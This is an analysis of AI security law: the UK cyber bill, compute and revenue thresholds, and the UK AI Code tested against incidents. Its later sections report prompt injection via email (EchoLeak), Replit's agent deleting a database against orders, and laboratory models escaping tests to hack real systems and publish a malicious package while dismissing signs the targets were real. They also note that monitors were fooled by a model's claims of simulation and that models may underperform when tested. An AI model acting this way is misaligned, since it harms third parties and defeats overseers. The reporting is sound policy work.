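None of this binds the furniture shop. It affects the laboratory mainly as a supplier, since a company that sells cloud services to federal agencies usually needs an authorisation based on the NIST catalogue. That authorisation has to cover only the service the agencies use, not the research cluster where the laboratory trains its next model. The state laws can also make NIST guidance binding. If a large developer cites a NIST overlay in the framework that California requires, it has to follow what it published.

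### A line drawn around essential services

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill assigns duties regardless of whether an organisation works with AI or how capable that AI is. It updates 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, it will add data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and businesses that control large electrical loads. Regulators will also be able to designate critical suppliers.

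The reason for that last power is a June 2024 attack on a company that provided pathology services to the National Health Service. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. No compute threshold would have identified the company, because its importance came from the number of hospitals that depended on it.

Organisations covered by the regime must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. They must notify their regulator of serious incidents, including those that have not yet disrupted anything, within 24 hours and report more fully within 72. Data centres and digital and managed service providers must also warn customers who are likely to be affected. The government expects this to cost less than £150 million a year. Unlike the AI Code, the regime has 12 regulators, who can say what "proportionate" means in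 their own sectors and impose penalties.

Suppose a hospital and the furniture shop use the same frontier model, one to draft discharge letters and the other to answer questions about sofas. The bill requires the hospital trust to manage the risk to its service, but does not cover the shop. Making the model does not in itself give the laboratory any duty, though the bill might cover it as a cloud provider or data centre operator, or if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic points out in SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* that organisations could end up responsible for risks in models they do not fully control. The hospital can limit what the model can access, but it cannot inspect how the laboratory trained it or guards its weights.

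### The AI amendment

The government's summary, last updated on 30 June 2026, lists no measure specific to AI. Ministers changed course after the summer's incidents, and by early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs*). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with cyber risks from AI and with loss of control (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

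Both documents mention the reporting of near misses, which could matter. If an AI agent working for a water company got around its permissions and reached the pump controls, but an engineer shut it down before it changed anything, the 2018 regulations would not require a report because nobody's water supply was disrupted. The bill's wider test might require one, and a specific rule on near misses would make clear whether it was required. The American state laws probably would not, since they mostly require reports only after death, injury or something close to a catastrophe.

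The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both accounts may be right, because an investigator who wants to know why an American model malfunctioned in a British hospital will learn little without the American company's help. How far the power goes will depend on the secondary legislation.

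Smith reads the amendment as bringing the laboratory under a law that otherwise mostly concerns its customers. But a power to inspect and test is different from a duty to defend weights against a particular kind of attacker, and the shop's chatbot would still not be covered.

Some parliamentarians want the bill to cover more. On 16 November, a House of Lords committee called the government complacent and urged it to widen the scope of cyber security regulation, according to Martin (2026) in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments eight days later, and the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill can become law once the two houses agree, but most of its new duties, including those on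 incident reports, data centres and managed service providers, will not take effect until secondary legislation is passed and businesses have had time to adjust.

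## Do compute and revenue thresholds select the right developers?

A tiered law works only if officials can tell in advance which models need the strongest protection. To identify them, legislators in California, New York and Illinois set thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026), which is a reason to doubt the American compute threshold.

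### Why legislators chose compute

For years compute predicted capability well, and Kaplan helped to establish that it did. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), he and his colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is the average error in its predictions of the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute (C) grew:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

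Training with ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Modest reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4, by outside estimates, with about 2 × 10^25. GPT-4 passed professional exams that earlier models had failed.

Compute is known before training starts, and it is also easier to agree on than capability. Two engineers who read the same computing logs should reach nearly the same total, but they might disagree for weeks about whether a model gives "serious" help with a weapon. Small businesses like the furniture shop can also tell without a lawyer whether they have performed 10^26 operations.

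*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, considered compute the most attractive cost-based threshold but thought it worked best alongside other measures. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, the report described compute thresholds as imperfect proxies that vary dramatically between types of model. For example, EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. Yet protein design is closer to the biological risks that worry legislators than most of what a chatbot does.

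### Frontier models below the threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need a lot of it to find those algorithms. But the compute used in a single training run is now a poorer indicator of what the resulting model can do.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that the models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run. SB 53 counts that training too, so its broad definition does not bring these models back above the threshold.

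In a reply in the thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, passed 10^26 operations and that several of the smaller Opus models did not. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models. But Anthropic adopted its third-level protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. A later Opus model trained with less than 10^26 operations could have the same ability and fall outside the law.

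Under the Act, published as California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, developers have almost no duties for models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. If a laboratory trains one model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another with 3 × 10^26, the larger model makes it a frontier developer. With enough revenue, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it need not describe how the laboratory protects the smaller model's weights. The laboratory also need not publish a transparency report for the smaller model. The Act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving such models. If the laboratory had never started a run above 10^26 operations, the Act would not cover it, even with revenue of $10 billion.

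The EU's lower threshold would catch the smaller model in this example. It might still miss some of Anthropic's models, depending on how far below 10^26 "considerably less" is.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. They expected the other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon, but more than a year later most new Claude models had not. Developers can easily count their compute, but outsiders mostly have to guess, and California's officials have no routine right to see the logs.

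Even when a law covers the right company, its reporting rules may not cover a serious incident. Outside analysts placed OpenAI above 10^26 operations in 2025, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Yet when its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

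### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^t operations.

The compute requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It drops below 10^25, the EU's threshold, after about 15 months. These estimates assume that the sixfold rate holds, and the dates change a good deal if it does not.

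| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Falls below 10^25 after | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 12 months | 10^24 |

The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly than gains on the largest training runs suggest, because some improvements work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A laboratory that measured a sixfold gain on its largest runs might then see a smaller gain on smaller runs. But the example spans a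 100,000-fold range of compute, and two years of sixfold annual gains cover only a 36-fold range, so the correction here is probably modest.

The fall may also be faster, because if public estimates of recent models' compute were too high, calculations that rely on them understate those models' efficiency. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 roughly tripled Anthropic's effective compute.

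Even the threefold rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation. Illinois's governor signed its act in July 2026, and its audits begin in January 2028. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at signing will need about 7 × 10^24 by then, so a company could develop it while staying far below the threshold that triggers an audit.

### The opposite complaint

Judging by Kaplan's figures, 10^26 is too high, but David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks 10^25 is too low. In an October 2026 post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he criticised a draft federal bill that uses the lower figure and that he says Anthropic wrote. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

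David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that established laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals.

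Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. If some frontier models used fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold near 10^27 would exempt most Claude models of 2026.

The worry about start-ups is better founded. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The real bill would be higher because chips rarely run at full speed and developers also pay for failed experiments, but computing tends to get cheaper. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems an exaggeration, because most start-ups build products on models that others trained.

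The bill's supporters could also point out that, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in two years' time will be roughly as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations today. The newly covered start-ups that Sacks wants to protect would then have models more capable than most of the Claude models of 2026. Whether those start-ups should have special duties depends on what the tier is for. If it is meant to cover any model that is dangerous whoever has it, such as one that can help a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and more companies should come under it each year. If it is meant to watch the few laboratories whose models do things no model has done before, the threshold should rise whenever the leaders train with more compute.

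Both complaints therefore come from the same trend, and no single threshold can resolve both. The American laws use the word "frontier", which suggests the second purpose, but they define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which suggests the first.

The first purpose also becomes a weaker reason to protect model weights over time. A falling threshold would eventually require start-ups to spend heavily on protecting abilities that are already public, unless the rules exempted models once a freely available one overtook them, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

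### Revenue and danger

Revenue is some evidence of whether a company can afford compliance, but very little evidence of whether its model is dangerous. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a company with $1 billion from investors could pay for more than a dozen runs before selling anything. For example, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product.

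If a company below SB 53's revenue threshold trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the law would not count it as a large developer. Yet it might be an easier target than an established laboratory, with fewer security staff and less experience with intruders.

The revenue threshold also applies with a delay, because the Act uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a laboratory's revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in January 2028. Its models could improve a great deal in the meantime.

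Singer and Phillips-Robins note that most of SB 53's requirements apply only above both thresholds. Requiring both keeps out companies that clearly do not belong, such as a supermarket chain with billions in revenue and no model of its own. But it also means a dangerous model escapes the main duties if its developer falls below either threshold. Legislators could instead use compute or capability to decide who must protect model weights, and use revenue to decide how much paperwork the developer must file. The EU's Code of Practice roughly does this for small companies in its upper tier, which get simpler reporting but no relief on security.

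### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Because those answers are already clear and correct, distillation needs much less compute than training a model from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six distilled models, which it made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its larger model R1.

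The compute for a student can stay well below either threshold. Imagine a teacher with 500 billion weights that writes a trillion tokens of training text. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, against six when training on one, so the text costs

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 operations.

Suppose a developer uses 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to generate training text with a large "teacher" model. Training a student model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of this text and ordinary data takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even though the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This total does not include the teacher's own training, which could have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

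A distilled "student" model seldom matches its teacher in every subject, so the teacher is usually the more dangerous of the two, and the threshold covers it. But a student can keep much of its teacher's skill in one subject, and it is cheaper to run and easier to copy. Legislatures can cover distillation directly, as New York's did in a bill it passed in 2025, which included any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

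### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a duty to keep them secret lasts only until release. Someone who steals the weights a month before release gets them only a month early. For these developers, testing before release matters much more than secrecy, because they cannot take the weights back if somebody later finds a dangerous use.

Several important open-weight models fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model beneath R1, used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

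6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's models, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that make a model ignore its rules. The vulnerability puts at risk anyone who builds a product on the model, and it reflects how the developer trained the model rather than how much compute it used.

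The table sets out how the thresholds treat four invented cases.

| Model and developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | California's SB 53 | EU's upper tier, if sold there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's biggest model | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Full duties | Presumed covered |
| Same laboratory's efficient model | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | No duties for this model | Presumed covered |
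| Start-up living on investment | 2 × 10^26 | None | Basic duties, no security description | Presumed covered |
| Distilled model, any developer | 7 × 10^24 | Any | No duties for this model | Covered only if the Commission designates it |

### Changing the number, or letting officials choose

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold. According to *California Reframes AI Regulations*, the California report recommends that laws triggered by compute or user numbers be flexible enough to stay useful. California's technology department will advise on SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them, so a new figure would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a change to a law's details that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

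Legislators can also set different thresholds for different kinds of models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered ESM3.

The Commission can designate a model for the upper tier regardless of compute, so it could reach a distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But officials have to notice the model first, and by the time they have gathered evidence about an open-weight model, thousands of people may have copies. Designation works better when a compute threshold already identifies most of the relevant developers and officials have to find only a few.

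A newer idea is to use loss itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models over time and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each would agree not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Because loss measures the result of the first stage of training, a loss limit would still cover a strong model trained with an efficient algorithm, which a compute threshold could miss.

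Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with equal loss could differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. Loss also varies with the text used to measure it, so regulators would need a common test text and would have to keep it out of the training data.

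### Testing what a model can do

Legislators have good reason to want direct tests of capability, which avoid the problem of efficient training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one demanding method, the threat simulation. For biological weapons, researchers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. If 10 of 50 novices succeed alone and 25 of 50 succeed with the model, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%.

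Such a trial takes weeks and much expert supervision, so developers rely on less demanding tests for most decisions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect.

A test can also miss an ability that a model has, so a low score is only limited evidence that the ability is absent. Researchers may use a poor prompt or withhold a tool that a real attacker would have. A thief might bring out a skill that did not appear in the laboratory by training the model for a few more weeks. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

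Developers use low scores to set an upper limit on risk. If a model cannot do a simplified version of a dangerous task, it presumably cannot do the real one. If it can do the simplified version, the developer needs a harder test to find out whether it can do the real one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that suitable tests are running out and suggests, among other things, measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet. Those problems are mostly mathematical, though, and solving them would reveal little about whether a model can help someone in a biology laboratory.

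Tests also come too late to prompt work on the slowest defences, such as a secure building, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. Compute is a better trigger for early steps, such as notifying a regulator and preparing defences, while test results are a better basis for deciding how strong the defences must eventually be. A fairly low compute threshold would then do less harm, because a start-up that crossed it would have to run tests rather than guard its model against foreign spies.

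### Drawing the line around companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing thresholds on the company instead of the model, for example on how much it spends on AI research and development. That would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and efficient models as well as wasteful ones. It also suits security better than a model-by-model rule, because an intruder on a laboratory's network can look for any model stored there, as well as the research notes that explain how to train the next one. Kaplan's remark that research depends heavily on compute suggests a similar measure, the total compute a company uses in a year.

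California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in December 2026 that takes a version of this approach. It would limit how much of their computing power the biggest laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and would have the Office of Emergency Services adjust the limits every quarter.

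Quarterly adjustment is much faster than amending a statute, but someone still has to decide which five laboratories are moving fastest. That requires a measure of progress, which raises the same problems with compute, loss and tests. A list of five also leaves out the sixth laboratory, however dangerous its model, and might never include a company that releases strong distilled models without doing much research of its own.

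## What attacks and accidents a universal minimum would stop

A threshold that covers the right laboratories still leaves out the furniture shop and its software supplier. How much that matters depends on what goes wrong at such firms and whether basic precautions would have stopped it.

### Firms that use AI without precautions for it

Many British businesses have adopted AI without any security measures aimed at it. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 already using it, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, 40% had some and 13% did not know. The UK government's 2024 consultation presented the 47% as a share of all respondents, but the other 111 firms answered a question about their intentions instead, and half of them expected to have such practices.

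These firms are not a fair sample of British business. DSIT chose seven groups of sectors where it expected heavy use of AI or where an attack could do the most damage to society, and it deliberately over-represented medium and large companies. Only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called took part. Across the country, the share of AI users with precautions was probably below 40%, because most businesses have fewer than ten employees and only 31% of the surveyed firms that size had any. Some of the precautions may also be weak, since 29% of the firms that had or planned them could not describe them when asked.

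DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has newer figures, from a representative sample of 2,112 businesses questioned in late 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had practices for managing its security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. So only about 7% of all businesses (0.31 × 0.24) had such practices. The newer figure includes firms that had not yet started using AI, so the drop from 40% to 24% does not show that firms became more careless.

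A firm without an AI security policy is not necessarily in danger. One small business told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. If the furniture shop's chatbot can only repeat what is already on the site, the shop has little to protect. It is more worrying that only 15% of businesses, and 12% of the smallest, formally review the security risks their immediate suppliers pose. Firms that do notice a weakness may still accept it. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business noticed that its new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, complained, and bought it anyway.

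The survey does not count attacks on AI systems, but it does show which attacks ordinary firms face most. About 38% of businesses had received phishing attacks in the previous year, while 1% had detected outsiders getting into their files or networks. The shop is still much more likely to face a fraudulent email than a manipulated chatbot, and AI-specific rules do little to stop such emails.

### The attacks on record by early 2024

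The best evidence the UK government had when it drafted its Code was a list of 22 attacks on AI systems in DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), though the summary gives the total as 23. The assessors, from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, stopped collecting material in February 2024. Judging by the descriptions, people who meant harm carried out only five of the attacks.

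Two of the five were frauds against face recognition. In China, two people fooled a Shanghai tax office's system by feeding it false camera images, then issued fake invoices worth $77 million. In California, a man in wigs got past an identity checker with forged driving licences and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The other three involved planted data or code. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive in 2016, somebody flooded a virus-sharing site with altered samples, and somebody put a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, under the same name as a component of the AI toolkit PyTorch. Computers that installed the toolkit's pre-release version downloaded the malicious package instead of the real component.

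The UK Code addresses most of these cases. Provision 5.4.1 requires checks on the inputs a model learns from, repeated when it keeps learning from its users, which Tay lacked. Provision 7.1 requires secure software supply chains, which would cover the PyTorch package. Provision 9.1 requires a security test before release, but this would have helped against the face recognition frauds only if someone had thought to test for wigs.

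Five attacks over about six years are too few to show that AI needs its own minimum standard. The assessors named the shortage of real cases as a limitation, and their interviews could not make up for it. They invited 17 organisations and interviewed seven. Two of these were academic experts, and only one of the five businesses had deployed its own AI system.

### Eight incidents since 2025

The table contains eight incidents that became public in 2025 or 2026, involved a live AI product or a real outside system, and have a publicly known cause. Among the incidents that met these criteria, we selected prominent ones that cover deployers, suppliers and frontier laboratories. This is not a random sample, so the totals have no statistical meaning. Requiring a publicly known cause also favours simple faults, because a company can explain a forgotten password much more easily than a covert intrusion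 by a foreign spy.

"Prevented" means that a company would have avoided the harm by carrying out the provision thoroughly. In the DeepSeek, Copilot and McDonald's cases, researchers found and reported the flaw, so the harm was mostly potential.

| Incident | Whose security failed | Relevant provisions of the UK Code | Effect of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek left a database of chat logs and secret keys open to the internet (January 2025) | Laboratory | 5.4, protect sensitive data; 6.1, control access | Prevented |
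| A hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's data (June 2025) | Supplier | 2.2, withstand attacks; 2.6, limit permissions | Limited |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot accepted "123456" as an administrator's password (June 2025) | Supplier and deployer | 6.1, control access; 2.7, check suppliers | Prevented |
| An intruder added an instruction to delete users' files to Amazon's coding assistant (July 2025) | Supplier | 7.1, secure the supply chain | Prevented |
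| Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database (July 2025) | Supplier and deployer | 2.6, limit permissions; 5.3.1, be able to restore | Prevented |
| Thieves used stolen access tokens from the sales chatbot Drift to copy data from hundreds of companies (August 2025) | Supplier and deployers | 6.1, control access; 2.6, limit permissions | Limited |
| OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Laboratory | 6.3, separate environments | Little effect |
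| Anthropic's models reached real systems from tests that should have been offline (disclosed July to September 2026) | Laboratory and supplier | 6.3, separate environments; 2.7, check suppliers | Prevented, if 6.3 covers tests |

None of the six incidents from 2025 depended on how much computing power was used to train a model. The security company Wiz could read more than a million lines of DeepSeek's logs because the database holding them had no password. The researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry guessed the password of an old test account and got into the system behind McDonald's chatbot, which Paradox.ai supplied. From there they could have reached the records of as many as 64 million job applications. Neither the American frontier laws nor the EU's upper tier would have required Paradox.ai to change that password.

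The Replit case was an accident. Jason Lemkin, an investor building an application with Replit's agent, had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Provision 2.6 concerns permissions, which the surrounding software enforces even if the model ignores its instructions. Without permission to write to the live database, the agent could not have deleted it. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit said it would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

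In the Drift case, attackers stole the tokens from the supplier, but the customers had decided what the tokens gave access to. Suppose the furniture shop had connected such a chatbot to its order records, which hold 6,000 addresses, 40 of them for customers awaiting delivery. If the shop let the chatbot read only open orders, a thief with the token would get 40 addresses instead of 6,000. The shop's compliance would limit the harm but not prevent the theft.

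The Copilot flaw that the security company Aim Security named EchoLeak shows the limits of this approach. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would read the email as background material, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. Provision 2.6 allows an AI system the permissions its job requires, and an office assistant's job requires reading people's email and files. Cutting those permissions enough to make the attack harmless would leave the assistant unable to do that job.

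Saying the attack would have been "prevented" also assumes a conscientious company. Provision 6.1 requires developers and deployers to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures". A firm could write a sound password policy and still forget the test account. A good tester would probably find it, which is one reason the testing specification ETSI is preparing matters more than the wording of the provisions.

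### When a laboratory's test environment is connected to the internet

The incidents of summer 2026 involved some of the most capable AI models, and one set began with an ordinary mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, among records its first search had missed.

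All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular supplied the environments. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

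In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real site, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package with that name on PyPI, a method an attacker had used against PyTorch in 2022. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials collected there to get further into the company's systems. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

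The Code's general rule on separated environments clearly applies to this case, but the wording of provision 6.3 fits less well. It covers "development and model tuning activities" and does not mention testing, and its stated purpose is to keep private training data from leaking out of the environment. A laboratory's lawyers could argue that a hacking exercise run by an outside company is not covered. They would have more trouble with provision 2.7, which requires due diligence on external providers, though it does not specify what to check. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "testing" to 6.3 and requiring developers to confirm that the separation works. Here, trying to open an outside website from each machine before the exercise began would have exposed the mistake.

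Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. So basic controls mattered at the frontier, at least in this case. Anthropic had adopted elaborate protections for its weights, but a network setting left the environments online, and the company did not monitor the exercises closely enough to notice for months. The fourth incident happened in January.

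Anthropic reported that the models got in through ordinary faults such as weak passwords and endpoints that required no password, without using any complex vulnerability. Neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed the intrusion. If the victims had met a basic security standard, breaking in would probably have been much harder for the most capable models available. That standard need not mention AI, because an AI system can attack a company that doesn't use AI.

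Isolation would have contained the models but not improved their behaviour. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After studying the records further, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The Code was written to protect AI systems from attackers, so none of its provisions concern a model's judgement in such a situation.

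The Code's recommendation that deployers analyse their logs would have helped, but less than it appears to. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Some that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated assertions that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. A log review is a weak safeguard if it relies on the model's own account of what it is doing, and making the review voluntary weakens it further.

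Two other cases show the limits of separating test environments. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw for which no update existed, so a developer that had fully followed provision 6.3 could have suffered the same escape. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A rule that test environments must be separate does not help when the connection is part of the test. Provision 2.6 fits this case better because it covers whether the test needed that access and whether anyone had assessed the risk, but it leaves those judgements to the testers.

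### What basic controls achieve elsewhere

Nobody has measured whether firms that follow the UK Code suffer fewer attacks. The nearest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme that has certified British organisations since 2014. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access limits, and malware protection.

An early study of the scheme, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), assessed whether the controls would stop known attacks. It used 200 vulnerabilities from the 2013 and 2014 editions of a public catalogue of software flaws, according to a later paper, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024). The controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. That figure is for catalogued flaws, not attacks on firms. It does not cover an employee who gives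 a password to a convincing caller, or an attacker who uses a flaw that is not yet in any catalogue.

Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019) reached a narrower conclusion in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* than the percentage suggests. They found that the controls work well against attackers who exploit vulnerabilities remotely with commodity-level tools, meaning tools that anyone can get. Still, intruders have breached several prominent British organisations that held the certificate at the time.

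The UK government's most recent evaluation of the scheme, from 2024, relies on the 2015 study for its technical evidence and adds surveys. One survey covered 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, for comparison with those that had. The government also announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim for a cyber incident, and that 82% of them were confident in the scheme. The insurance figure is more interesting, because organisations can be confident in the scheme without being protected by it.

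The 92% lower claim rate among certified firms is still only a correlation, because organisations that seek a certificate probably take more care in other ways. Suppose that each year 10 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim, compared with 0.8 in every 1,000 certified firms. If firms as careful as the certified ones would have made 4 claims per 1,000 without the scheme, the scheme itself accounts for 3.2 of the 9.2 claims avoided, or about a third. Nobody knows the real claim rate for equally careful firms without the scheme. An experiment that offered certification to randomly chosen firms would supply it, and the government could run a similar one for the AI Code.

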